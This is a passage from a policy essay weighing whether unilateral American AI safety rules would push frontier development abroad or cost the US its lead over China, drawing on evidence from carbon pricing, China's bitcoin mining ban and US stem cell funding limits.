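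Trump's remark that winning would help to address the risks suggests another harm from falling behind, since a leading country may be better placed to set safety standards for others. If losing the lead makes foreign AI more dangerous for that reason, the added danger belongs in the leakage rate. Including it in the harm from lost power as well would count it twice.

China's leaders can make the same calculation about the United States. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* notes that China is having its own debate about whether it can put safety first without losing the race. The two governments could then end up in a prisoner's dilemma.

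### Sunstein's reply and Reardon's rejoinder

On 17 September 2026, a few days after Trump's and Johnson's remarks, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein replied in *AI Regulation and the China Question* to people who think American AI rules make no sense without an agreement with China. He divides their view into the claim that the United States would fall behind and the claim that the rules would achieve nothing because the same harms would arise anyway.

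Sunstein begins with the Clean Air Act, which protects Americans from pollution by American power plants. Nobody says that the United States should have waited for China before passing it. People can already sue AI companies for libel, trespass or fraud, and few would suspend those laws until China adopts similar ones. Sunstein imagines a commission that builds on such laws to protect property and cybersecurity. Since its purpose would be to prevent domestic harm, China's inaction would be mostly irrelevant.

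Climate change is a harder case, because emissions anywhere harm people everywhere. Sunstein argues that American cuts benefit Americans even if no other country acts, because they reduce some of the warming that harms the United States and also reduce other air pollutants. He considers whether holding back might help secure an international agreement, but thinks it more likely that domestic rules encourage other countries to act.

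He accepts that an AI rule can backfire. A rule meant to prevent AI cyberattacks might also hold back AI that defends against them. He therefore supports a commission only if it protects against serious domestic risks without stifling desirable innovation or endangering American interests.

In a comment on the post, Matt Reardon conceded that some rules are worthwhile whatever competitors do, but thought Sunstein had answered a different question. In Reardon's view, the current dispute is about rules strong enough to make people feel very secure against existential risk. Many people in it assume that the race becomes winner-take-all once AI passes some capability threshold, and see a small chance that the same development ends in disaster for everyone. Nobody knows how large either effect is, so Reardon doubts that the better-understood economics of emissions is much of a guide.

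Sunstein's argument about domestic harm is convincing when both the victim and the cause are domestic. If an American company's model accidentally breaks into an American hospital's network, a rule that would have prevented the accident is useful whatever happens in China. Some such events would be large enough to count as catastrophes under the draft laws described earlier, so his reply covers more than ordinary fraud and libel. But if an attacker can do the same damage with a Chinese open-weight model, an American rule prevents the harm only when the attacker would have used an American model.

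Sunstein's climate argument is the one that applies to an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI. Reducing the risk from American developers benefits Americans even if China does nothing, as the $4.4 trillion example shows. The argument fails only if leakage or lost power cancels the benefit, and Sunstein doesn't estimate either. His condition that rules must not endanger American interests also leaves the main disagreement open, because opponents of pacing think it would endanger them.

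Reardon is right that if the stakes are winner-take-all, a country's largest loss could be its loss of power. But that loss would depend on whether the delay is longer than the country's lead. If all that matters is who reaches the threshold first, a country with a secure six-month lead loses nothing from mild rules that delay it by one month, but could lose everything from strict rules that delay it by seven.

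Uncertainty about the lead weakens that defence of mild rules. Suppose the American lead is equally likely to be any length from zero to twelve months. Each month of delay then adds about 8 percentage points to the chance of coming second. In the example above, where Americans would pay $50 trillion to avoid coming second, one month of delay would make the rule fail.

The chance of disaster reduces the value of winning, because a country gains little from reaching the threshold first if it then loses control of what it has built. Bauschard similarly asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength.

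### Disclosure, testing and pacing

The leakage objection is weakest against disclosure laws. They hardly slow anyone, so they can't cause much leakage, although they may not prevent much harm either. Before GPT-6 existed, Astral Codex Ten estimated that the dangerous-capability tests in the main American safety bills might cost a company $25 million a year, and that training GPT-6 would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion. People at AI companies thought staff, complexity and delay would bring the total to about 1% of training costs. Even if later rules doubled this to 2%, a company able to train a model ten times as large as China's best could still train one about 9.8 times as large.

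Testing and licensing laws fall in between. Much of their benefit comes from safer models, which keeps m low in the leakage formula. Sunstein's argument covers them to the extent that they prevent accidents or attacks involving models from domestic developers. A company waiting for a release licence can also continue its internal research, so the public may get a model later without the country losing as much of its technical lead. Reardon's worry becomes serious if approval takes months or if a regulator can refuse a model.

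The objection has its full force against a unilateral pacing law, because the law is meant to slow developers down. Sunstein's point about domestic harm helps little here, since people want pacing mainly to prevent disasters that would cross borders. The law could still pass the national test if the delay is short compared with the lead, or if developers use the time to make their systems much safer. Astral Codex Ten makes a similar concession, predicting that competition with China will become a relevant reply to safety proposals if rules become strict enough to slow American AI substantially, especially once China has solved its shortage of advanced chips.

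## How much earlier unilateral rules leaked

Economists can't yet measure how much frontier development would reappear abroad after a catastrophe rule, but they have measured leakage from other rules that one country or group of countries made alone. The results range from no clear leakage to almost complete leakage across carbon prices, China's ban on bitcoin mining and American limits on funding for stem cell research.

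### Carbon prices

A carbon price makes companies pay for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The European Union has had one since 2005 through an emissions market, in which power stations and factories need a tradable permit for every tonne. The leakage rate is defined as it is for a catastrophe rule, but is measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide instead of risk.

Carbon leaks mainly through trade and fuel prices. A European steelmaker has to pay the carbon price and a rival in a country without one doesn't, so the European company loses orders (overtaking) and may build its next plant abroad (relocation). The fuel-price channel works even if no company loses business to a competitor. When Europe burns less coal and gas, world prices fall and buyers elsewhere burn more. Leakage can also be negative. If the carbon price leads European companies to develop cleaner technology and foreign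 companies adopt it, emissions abroad fall too.

Most estimates of leakage come from economic models that predict a policy's effects, not from observed effects. In *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses*, Branger and Quirion (2014) combined 310 such estimates from 25 studies. The estimates were typically between 5% and 25%, with a mean of 14%, which would leave 86% of a carbon price's effect intact.

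A newer review, *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026), found more leakage. The 25 modelling studies it examined gave estimates from −8% to 90%, with a mean of 27%. Part of the difference may come from the choice of models. Models of a whole economy gave rates about 17 percentage points lower than narrower models, many of which cover only energy or a few polluting industries. Chen and colleagues warn against applying their average to any particular market.

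Both reviews found that leakage shrinks as more countries take part. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, covering another 10% of world emissions lowers the estimated leakage rate by nearly 5 percentage points. The effect also depends on which countries join. They cite a model by Paroussos and colleagues in which leakage through trade falls from 28% to 3% if China joins the European effort. Branger and Quirion found that border charges on imports from countries without a carbon price lower the rate by 6 percentage points.

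Studies of what happened after carbon markets opened have found less leakage through trade than many models predict. A review by Chen and colleagues pooled 13 estimates from three studies and found an average effect on trade of 3%, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, whose work the review covers, found no significant evidence that multinational companies shifted emissions to their sites outside Europe. The OECD's *The European Union Emissions Trading System and its economic and environmental impacts* estimates that the European market lowered carbon emissions by 10% between 2005 and 2012, while its effect on companies' economic results was insignificant or positive.

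The wider evidence on environmental rules is similar. Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017), in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness*, reviewed research on trade, jobs, productivity and where companies put their plants. They found that rules can have real adverse effects on all four in the short run, especially in industries that use a lot of energy or pollute heavily, but that these effects are small compared with general trends in production. They concluded that rules also encourage companies to invent cleaner technology, but that the gains don't appear to cover what the rules cost those companies.

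The low trade figures partly reflect the European carbon market's lenient treatment of its heaviest polluters. Most of the studies cover the market's first three phases, when vulnerable industries received many free permits. Companies had little reason to leave because the rules cost them little, so these studies can't show what a strict rule would have done. Wang and Kuusi, who measured the carbon embodied in imports, did find a little leakage.

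The evidence of leakage is clearer for investment than for trade. Chen and colleagues pooled 25 estimates from four studies and found that carbon markets significantly increased investment outside the regulated area. Studies of Italian and German companies found the effect mostly in industries that trade heavily or can move easily. In China, regional trial markets pushed investment to other regions and abroad within about three years, even though their carbon price averaged only $5 a tonne. Some of these studies count new subsidiaries, which is a weak measure of leakage because a company can open a foreign office without moving emissions there. D'Arcangelo and Galeotti also found investment leakage from the European market, but judged the overall effect small.

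Carbon pricing in the electricity sector has also caused leakage. California and a group of north-eastern American states put a price on carbon from power generation, but neighbouring states on connected grids did not, so utilities could import electricity instead of generating it. Caron and colleagues modelled the California market and estimated leakage of 45%. Studies of the north-eastern market found that plants outside it, mainly gas-fired ones, generated more. Some of that gas power replaced coal power, so the extra generation did less damage per unit than the generation it displaced.

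Neither kind of study gives a complete answer. Many models assume that capital can't move between countries, so they miss the investment leakage that the later studies found. The later studies use observed data, but other changes, such as recessions, can hide the effect of a carbon price or be mistaken for it. These studies also can't estimate leakage across the whole economy. For example, comparing regulated and unregulated companies would largely miss the effect of a fall in world fuel prices, which affects both groups.

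### China's ban on bitcoin mining

Bitcoin mining is the case that best supports the leakage objection. Miners run specialised computers that compete to process transactions in the digital currency, and the winners receive new bitcoins. In 2021 the Chinese government banned mining, citing financial stability and energy conservation, according to a Reuters report carried by GulfBase (2025).

The best figures on where the miners went come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. Miners usually join pools, which combine their computing power and share the rewards. Four pools, representing about 37% of the Bitcoin network's computing power, gave the centre data on their members' locations (Rauchs, 2021, *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*).

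The table shows each country's share of world mining. The first three columns are Cambridge figures. The last column uses industry estimates from *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026), which may not be strictly comparable.

| | April 2021, before the ban | August 2021 | January 2022 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21% | 12% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% | 37% |
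| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% | Under 2% |
| Russia | 7% | 11% | 5% | 17% |

When China banned Bitcoin mining, the network's total computing power fell immediately. It dropped by 38% in June 2021, and Rauchs's *Geographic shift* (2021) notes that this roughly matched China's share before the crackdown. It then rose by 20% over July and August, which suggests that some Chinese equipment was already running abroad. By 21 December it had almost returned to its old level, and in February 2022 it reached a new record, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022).

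China's share roughly halved between April 2021 and January 2022, while the world total returned to about its earlier level. Miners elsewhere therefore added about as much computing power as Chinese miners removed. If the ban caused all of that growth, the leakage rate was near 100%, but it probably didn't, because the American share had already risen from 4% to 17% between September 2019 and April 2021, while China's fell from 76% to 46%.

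Two features of bitcoin mining made this possible. First, the machines were so easy to move that, even before the ban, Chinese miners moved them every year to follow cheap hydropower. In 2020, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 15% at the start of the rainy season to 61% at its peak, while Xinjiang's fell from 55% to 10%. Second, the network issues new bitcoins on a fixed schedule, regardless of how many computers compete for them. When the Chinese machines stopped, the remaining miners split the same reward, so they had an immediate reason to buy more machines.

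Miners can disguise where they are, which seriously weakens the location data. Germany and Ireland together appeared to have 9% of world mining in August 2021, although Rauchs knew of little or no real mining in either country. In September, China's reported share jumped from zero to 22%. Nobody could have built that many hidden sites in a month, so the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance thinks many miners had probably stayed in China and routed their connections through other countries. If so, the August figures overstate how much mining had moved abroad. The fall in June was real, however, because the network's total power doesn't depend on where miners say they are.

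Covert mining has continued in China. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put China's share at 14% in late 2025, behind only the United States and Russia. That share has since fallen to 12%, and ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that experts believed raids in Xinjiang in December 2025 had reduced Chinese mining. Some countries that took in the displaced miners later restricted them too. Kazakhstan suffered power cuts, raised taxes on mining and cracked down on unregistered operators, and by mid-2026 Philpot no longer listed it among the ten largest mining countries.

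The ban may even have made bitcoin's climate impact worse, according to research by de Vries and colleagues cited by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. Chinese miners had used a lot of hydropower in the rainy season. If their replacements used dirtier electricity, leakage could exceed 100% when measured in emissions, even though it did not when measured in computing power.

The ban could still have met its goals. The Chinese government wanted to protect its own financial system and save its own electricity, and mining in Texas or Kazakhstan threatened neither. Sunstein's defence of AI rules that target domestic harm relies on the same reasoning.

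### American limits on stem cell funding

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any kind of cell in the body. A team at the University of Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998, and the work was controversial because it destroyed embryos. In August 2001, President George W. Bush announced that federal money could be used for research on existing cell lines (stocks of cells that scientists keep growing in a laboratory), but not to create or study new ones. Companies, donors and state governments could still fund work on new lines, but scientists who also took federal money had to keep the two kinds of work in separate laboratories.

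In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) studied how this changed American research. They took 16 important stem cell papers from before the policy and separately counted the later papers by American and foreign authors that cited them. To estimate what would have happened without the policy, they did the same for 51 important papers on RNA interference, a method of switching off genes. The policy didn't affect that field, which had its own breakthrough in the United States in 1998.

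In 2002 and 2003, the United States produced 59% fewer stem cell papers than expected, given the amount of foreign work and the comparison with RNA interference research. The shortfall shrank to an average of 29% between 2004 and 2007, and by 2007 it was no longer statistically detectable.

Scientists found ways around the limits. Output at the 25 leading American research universities fell in 2002 and 2003, then recovered almost completely. Other American institutions recovered only partly. The leading universities could raise private money more easily. Harvard, for example, set up a stem cell institute in 2004 that had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. State money probably didn't start the recovery, because no state paid out research grants until December 2005. American scientists also worked with partners in countries with looser rules, and the policy had no visible effect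 on the number of papers they wrote together after 2001.

A fall in American output relative to foreign output isn't enough to show leakage, since it could happen without any increase abroad. Furman and colleagues found no significant change in the field's worldwide output compared with RNA interference. They call this estimate worldwide, but it mainly reflects research outside the United States because their equation has a separate term for the American difference. The estimate therefore gives no clear sign that foreign scientists took over the work Americans had dropped. But a study built on 16 papers could easily miss a modest increase.

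The study has other weaknesses. The decline began in 2001, while scientists were still waiting for Bush's decision, so uncertainty may have caused part of it. Counting citations to older papers also misses research in entirely new directions. When Furman and colleagues used other stem cell research as the comparison, they found an American decline only in 2002 and 2003. They considered this a poor comparison because scientists could switch to adult or animal cells when embryonic work became difficult. If they did, part of the displaced research stayed in the United States in another form.

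### What makes a rule leak

Four features explain much of the difference between the cases: how easily equipment and staff can move, how much the rule costs, how much the activity depends on the home country, and whether others can supply the same thing.

| | Carbon prices | Bitcoin mining ban | Stem cell funding limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mobility** | Existing plants stay, but new investment can go elsewhere | Miners can move machines within a season | Scientists could work with foreign partners without moving |
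| **Cost of obeying** | Often low, because many companies got free permits | The whole business | Federal money for new cell lines |
| **Dependence on the home country** | High where goods are costly to transport | Very low, because the network pays miners anywhere | High, because American universities and donors supported the work |
| **Supply by others** | Easy for electricity on a shared grid, harder for specialised products | Identical and immediate | Few laboratories had the skills at first |
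| **Leakage** | Average of 14% or 27% in models, with little detected in trade afterwards | Near 100% of computing power, if the ban caused all the growth abroad | No clear rise abroad |

Cost is the least straightforward of these factors, because leakage depends on how the cost of obeying a rule compares with the cost of escaping it. A company won't move to avoid a trivial expense, but across the carbon studies, higher carbon prices were not associated with more leakage. China's trial markets lost investment at $5 a tonne, probably because a company could avoid the charge by expanding in the next province.

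Frontier AI has some of the features that made bitcoin mining leak. It runs on specialised chips in data centres, and developers can serve customers over the internet from another country. The two industries also compete for the same sites. Philpot reports that publicly listed mining companies have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and other high-performance computing.

In other ways frontier AI is closer to stem cell research. It depends on scarce specialists, and few organisations can do the most advanced work. American developers also have many customers at home, and a company that moved abroad might lose them if the rule covered sales as well as development. And AI has no equivalent of bitcoin's fixed reward. When an American company delays a model, some customers may turn to a Chinese model, but the lost revenue doesn't automatically go to competitors.

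How much developers lose by obeying a rule depends on the kind of rule, and they lose most under rules that slow development. Whether others can supply the same thing depends mainly on whether China takes part. An American rule without China leaves the one serious competitor unrestricted, so leakage could be very high. If China joins, the rule covers nearly every developer that could fill the gap, and leakage could be very low, as in the model where European leakage through trade almost disappeared.

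Even an accurate leakage rate would leave out part of what worries critics of AI rules. With a carbon price, 14% leakage means that increases abroad offset only 14% of the domestic cut in emissions. In a winner-take-all race, a country can lose first place if its rules delay it by more than its lead, even if the leakage rate is zero. Temporary setbacks also matter more in such a race. American stem cell research took until 2007 to recover from a policy announced in 2001, but the delay did not shut it out of the field. The American lead over China in AI is a matter of months, so a setback that long could decide the outcome.

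## Whether developers would leave or foreign rivals would overtake them

An AI company could copy its best model to a server in another country within hours. Moving its chips and staff and securing enough electricity there would take far longer, and without them the company would soon fall behind.

### What a developer would have to move

The United States has about 75% of the world's AI compute. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts China's share at about 15% and that of all other countries combined at about 10%, and projects little change through 2027. If these figures roughly reflect where the compute is located, an American developer that moved anywhere but China would have to find capacity within that 10%, much of which other customers already use.

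*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) compares China with the G7 countries and their partners at each stage of the AI industry. It rates the G7 group dominant in chips and cloud computing, China ahead in energy, and the two sides level in AI models. China has the best power supply, but it is also where American export controls make advanced chips hardest to get.

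Building new data centres takes months at best. In 2024, Elon Musk's xAI got 100,000 chips running in Memphis in 122 days, which was unusually fast and depended on having an empty factory to use. Work on OpenAI's much larger site in Abilene, Texas, began in mid-2024, and the first buildings were running about 15 months later. A company that spent 15 months rebuilding abroad to escape a 30-day government test would lose as much time as 15 such tests would take.

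A company could also leave gradually, by keeping its American data centres and building new ones elsewhere. When carbon prices shifted emissions abroad, they did so mainly through new investment. OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi in 2025, when no American catastrophe rule was in force, so companies already have other reasons to build abroad, and a strict rule could add to them.

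Developers can also rent computers in a country where they have no staff. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 an American agency was studying how Chinese AI companies legally rent Nvidia chips overseas. The US Commerce Department restricted the practice in November, according to *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026) and *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* (Haslam, 2026). An American company could also rent overseas to avoid a domestic rule that covered only computers on American soil. It would still need a provider with enough advanced chips, and most large cloud companies are American.

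Researchers are more mobile than data centres. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a finding that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 did their first degree in China. Many of them have already moved country for work and could do so again. But they also need compute and salaries, and the United States has more money to fund both. It attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion for China.

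### Threats to leave

Companies often warn that strict rules will drive AI development away. Abiri quotes OpenAI telling the American government in 2025 that "regulatory arbitrage" would favour countries with little oversight, and telling the British government that investment would go where the rules encourage AI. In a survey by Tech Nation, a network for British technology companies, 43% of founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad. Such statements are weak evidence because the people making them would gain from lighter rules and lose nothing by complaining.

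In May 2023, while the EU was still drafting its AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, threatened that the company would stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply. Within days he wrote that it had no plans to leave. OpenAI announced an office in Dublin that September, and in 2025 it signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models.

The episode doesn't prove such threats are always empty. The EU changed the text before passing the Act in 2024, after lobbying by OpenAI and others, so the company never had to decide whether to stay under the draft Altman disliked. His threat may have helped soften that draft. Altman was also talking about giving up European customers, which wouldn't have moved any development, because OpenAI developed its models in San Francisco.

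### Rules on selling in a market

A company can't escape the EU AI Act by moving, because the duties for general-purpose models apply to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever its offices are. These companies must document how their models work and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open models. Developers of models with "systemic risk", a group presumed to include any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, must also test them, assess and reduce the risk of very large harm, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

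A developer that moved from Paris to Dubai would have the same duties under EU law for as long as it sold to Europeans. Those duties also apply to Chinese developers that release models in Europe, although the EU would find it harder to collect a fine from a company with no offices or assets there.

Rules on selling can also spread to countries that never adopted them. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. If the European market is too valuable to give up and separate versions of a product are expensive, companies follow EU rules everywhere. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung expected some requirements of the draft AI Act to spread this way and other governments to copy parts of the law. They thought large American technology companies would be especially likely to follow the requirements worldwide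 for systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

The argument is stronger for some safety duties than for others. A company trains one very expensive model and sells it worldwide, so a test of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon is valid for customers in Ohio as well as in Lyon. But a filter that blocks certain answers is easy to switch on for European users alone.

Companies have sometimes delayed or withheld products in Europe. Google opened its Bard chatbot to 180 countries in May 2023 but did not offer it in the EU until July. In 2024, Meta withheld versions of its Llama models that can process images from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation there. Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones about five months after their American launch. Privacy and competition law were the main obstacles in these cases, since the AI Act's duties for general-purpose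 models did not apply until August 2025.

These cases count against the Brussels effect, but they are not leakage. When Meta withheld a model from Europe, it still built the model in the same place and offered it everywhere else. The European rules did not improve safety outside Europe, but they made no one less safe. An American company would also find it much harder to withhold products from the United States, its home and largest market.

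Like release licences, rules on selling miss models that a company uses only internally. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A pacing law has to cover that work, so it must apply to companies or computers instead of sales. If it applies only to computers in one country, a developer can avoid it by using computers elsewhere.

### How far ahead the United States is

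Overtaking depends on how large the American lead is and how much of it a rule would use up.

In June 2026, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, put the US lead over China at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). Sacks was arguing against regulation, and a short lead supports his argument. But The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* also places the best Chinese models only months behind. It reports that GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best of the previous generation of American models, though Chinese companies may need longer to catch up with Mythos, Anthropic's most advanced model at the time.

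The American lead in compute is much larger. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, estimates that the compute installed in the United States in 2027 will be about six times all the compute available to Chinese companies, or 12 times if the US government strictly enforces its controls. The table gives the ratio under two possible policies.

| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
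|---|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese companies rent American compute through large American cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Block remote access and smuggling, and withdraw licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China | 12 | 17 | 5 |

In these scenarios, China's own chip production affects the American advantage in 2030 at least as much as American policy does. Under strict controls, that advantage could more than triple or stay close to today's level, depending on how many chips China can make. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled compromise between the two policies.

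Other estimates also suggest that the United States has a large lead over China in AI computing power. According to the AI Futures Project, Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025 and paid around 60% more for the same compute, which would leave American companies with about 6.4 times as much new compute. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei would produce only 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027, even if it made far more chips than most people expect.

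Smuggling makes all such figures uncertain. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says its data show that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China, which is more power than OpenAI planned for its entire Abilene site.

Astral Codex Ten estimated in 2025 that a tenfold advantage in compute gives a lead of one to two years. If every further tenfold increase adds the same lead, a sixfold advantage gives 9 to 19 months and a twelvefold advantage 13 to 26 months. Sacks's estimate of six to nine months is at or below the bottom of the sixfold range, so Chinese models seem to be closer to American ones than their compute would suggest. Astral Codex Ten doubts that Chinese developers use compute more efficiently, and says that advances in one country quickly reach the other.

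### Abiri's three assumptions

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, gives the name "Regulation Sacrifice" to the view that a country should put off AI safety rules until it has won the race. He argues that this makes sense only if three assumptions all hold:

- **Durable lead:** moving faster for a while produces an advantage that rivals can't soon erase.
- **Low drag:** safety rules slow developers enough to matter, so removing them gives a useful boost.
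- **Net benefit:** reaching the frontier first adds more to a country's security than hasty development takes away.

Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index as evidence against a durable American lead. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Over 2024, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and from 24.3 points to 1.6 on a test of competition mathematics.

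These numbers exaggerate the change somewhat. Arena ratings work like chess ratings, which have no natural zero, so a percentage difference between them is hard to interpret. Given the models' ratings at the time, the fall from 9.3% to 1.7% means that the share of voters who would have preferred the American model fell from about 65% to 53%. On the other two tests, the best models from both countries were close to full marks by late 2024, which left little room for a gap.

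Abiri also points to falling costs. The price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (words or parts of words) in about two years. The cost of training a model as good as GPT-3 fell from $4.6 million in 2020 to $450,000 in 2022. A rival can therefore match last year's models cheaply, but the leader can use the same savings, so they don't by themselves close the gap between them.

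Abiri's broader point that AI leads are short is still well supported, since even Sacks claims a lead of only months. But it also helps his opponents, because if Chinese developers can erase a lead in months, they can pass an American developer that a rule delays by months. Abiri could reply that American developers would then catch up just as quickly, so being second for a while would do little harm. That reply holds if progress stays gradual, but not if the race is winner-take-all.

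His evidence on whether rules slow companies down comes mostly from outside frontier AI. IBM said that standards for tracking the origin of its data cut data clearance time by around 60%. Britain's regulatory sandbox, which lets financial companies test products under supervision, shortened approval by 40%, and companies that completed it successfully attracted 6.6 times as much investment as others. But IBM was describing its own programme, and the sandbox offers a quicker route through existing rules. The companies that succeeded in it were probably stronger to begin with.

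Abiri also relies on environmental rules, which he says consistently encourage innovation. He credits California's requirement that carmakers sell zero-emission cars with helping to create Tesla. Rules can create new industries, but a review he cites, by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, did not find that the gains from innovation covered the costs of environmental rules.

Chinese rules are a better test because they bind AI developers and have caused delays. Since 2023, companies have had to register and test generative AI models before offering them to the public. Sheehan (2026) writes in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China* that some companies waited several months for approval and others gave up on generative AI. The search company Baidu had to hold back its ERNIE Bot for about six months. Abiri mentions this delay to show that China does regulate AI, but it also shows that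 a review can last as long as the American lead.

Approval later became much faster, and most leading models passed within weeks once companies knew what documents to supply. By March 2025, regulators had registered 346 services. Over the same period, China largely caught up with the United States. Sheehan thinks talent, capital and compute matter much more than regulation, and he doesn't credit the rules for China's progress. He also thinks capital and compute have since helped American companies regain some of their advantage.

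China's experience is encouraging for testing laws, with two reservations. The rules covered services offered to the public, so companies could keep developing new models while they waited to launch a service. Chinese companies were also behind American ones, so they could copy American advances during a delay, which the leader could not do.

On net benefit, Abiri argues that racing gives rivals the same dangerous abilities a few months later. In the near term he worries about cyberattacks and mass disinformation, later about AI that helps small groups make biological weapons, and in the long term about systems nobody can control. These are good reasons for every country to regulate, but they don't settle whether the United States should act alone, because rivals could still create the same dangers. Whether it should depends partly on how much a slower United States would slow China.

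### How rivals learn from the leader

Chinese developers learn from American ones through published research, open-weight models and employees who take their know-how to new jobs. According to Abiri, developers released about two thirds of the new foundation models of 2023 openly. Theft and the distillation described earlier are other routes. Anthropic claims that Chinese companies have come close to American ones only because of talent, loopholes in export controls and large-scale distillation. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, because it sells the models that these companies copy and wants tighter controls.

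*AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) reports a September 2026 analysis arguing that an American slowdown would slow China too. The analysis compares the United States to a speedboat and China to a water skier behind it. It attributes China's reliance on distillation to its limited compute, about a tenth of the American total.

Comparing Chinese developers to a water skier towed behind a boat leaves out that they also do a lot of their own research. A country with its own researchers and chips can overtake the leader.

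A simple model with illustrative numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose the leader normally makes one month of progress each month and is six months ahead. Each month, the rival makes 0.4 months of progress from its own research, plus 0.1 for every month it is behind, because a larger gap leaves more to copy. When it is six months behind, it makes 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 month of progress, so the gap stays the same. The table compares this rival with one that copies nothing and always moves at full speed.

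| | Rival that copies nothing | Rival that copies the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's progress in a year if the leader runs at full speed | 12 months | 12 months |
| Rival's progress in a year if the leader runs at half speed | 12 months | 9.5 months |
| Leader's remaining lead after that slower year | None | 2.5 months |
| Time for the rival to draw level if the leader stops | 6 months | 9 months |

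When the leader runs at half speed for a year, it gives up six months of progress and the copying rival loses 2.5 months. Leakage is then negative, because the rule reduces dangerous development abroad as well as at home. But the lead still shrinks, and it would settle at one month if the leader kept up half speed indefinitely. If the leader made less than 0.4 months of progress per month, the rival's rate without copying, the rival would eventually pass it.

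The speedboat argument is therefore encouraging about risk, but it only partly eases concerns about losing power to rivals. It also applies only to rules that slow the whole American industry. If a rule slowed one company while its American competitors kept releasing better models, Chinese developers could copy those instead.

A law that delays a model's public release while its developer continues research internally could lengthen the American lead, because it leaves Chinese companies with less to distil. Astral Codex Ten notes that SB 53 requires developers to explain how they protect unreleased models from theft. Better protection would also make copying harder.

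American companies are already trying to stop distillation, according to The Economist. If they succeed, an American slowdown will have less effect on Chinese progress, but the United States will also have more time before China catches up. In the model, halving the amount that the rival can copy eventually doubles the lead to 12 months. If the leader then stops, the rival needs about 18 months to catch up instead of nine.

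### How much delay each kind of rule causes

The exchange rate between compute and time can also be used to convert the cost of a disclosure law into days. A rule that adds 2% to the cost of training, the upper figure mentioned earlier, is equivalent to a delay of three to six days. The table compares this delay with others, assuming that the American lead is six to nine months and that developers do nothing useful while they wait.

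| Rule | Delay for one model | Share of the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and basic tests that add 2% to training costs | 3 to 6 days | 1% to 3% |
| Government testing for 30 days before release | 30 days | 11% to 16% |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days before a model helps to build the next one | 60 to 90 days | 22% to 49% |
| Approval that takes as long as ERNIE Bot's did | 6 months | 67% to 100% |

The 30-day test resembles the programme in the order Trump signed in June 2026, except that companies can refuse to take part. Sheehan notes that a cancelled draft allowed 90 days. Amodei proposed the wait of 60 to 90 days.

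For most of these rules, the actual loss would be smaller, because research can continue during a release test, and engineers could keep working with the help of older models during Amodei's wait. But the delays would recur with each new generation of models. If a company built two generations a year and could do nothing during each 90-day wait, it would lose about six months of progress every year. If China kept its pace, a nine-month lead would be gone in 18 months.

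The delay from a pacing law has no fixed length. Bauschard quotes Amodei as arguing that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. This rule is sensible but hard to apply when estimates of the lead differ by months. If the United States used up its whole lead, it would also have no margin for error.

Government action has already made two of America's most capable models unavailable worldwide for 18 days, in June 2026, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). According to The Economist, the government at first restricted Anthropic's Fable model only for people who weren't American, but Anthropic thought it could comply only by blocking everyone. Eighteen days is 7% to 10% of a lead of six to nine months, but the delay to technical progress was probably much shorter,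 because blocking access to a finished model doesn't stop work on the next one.

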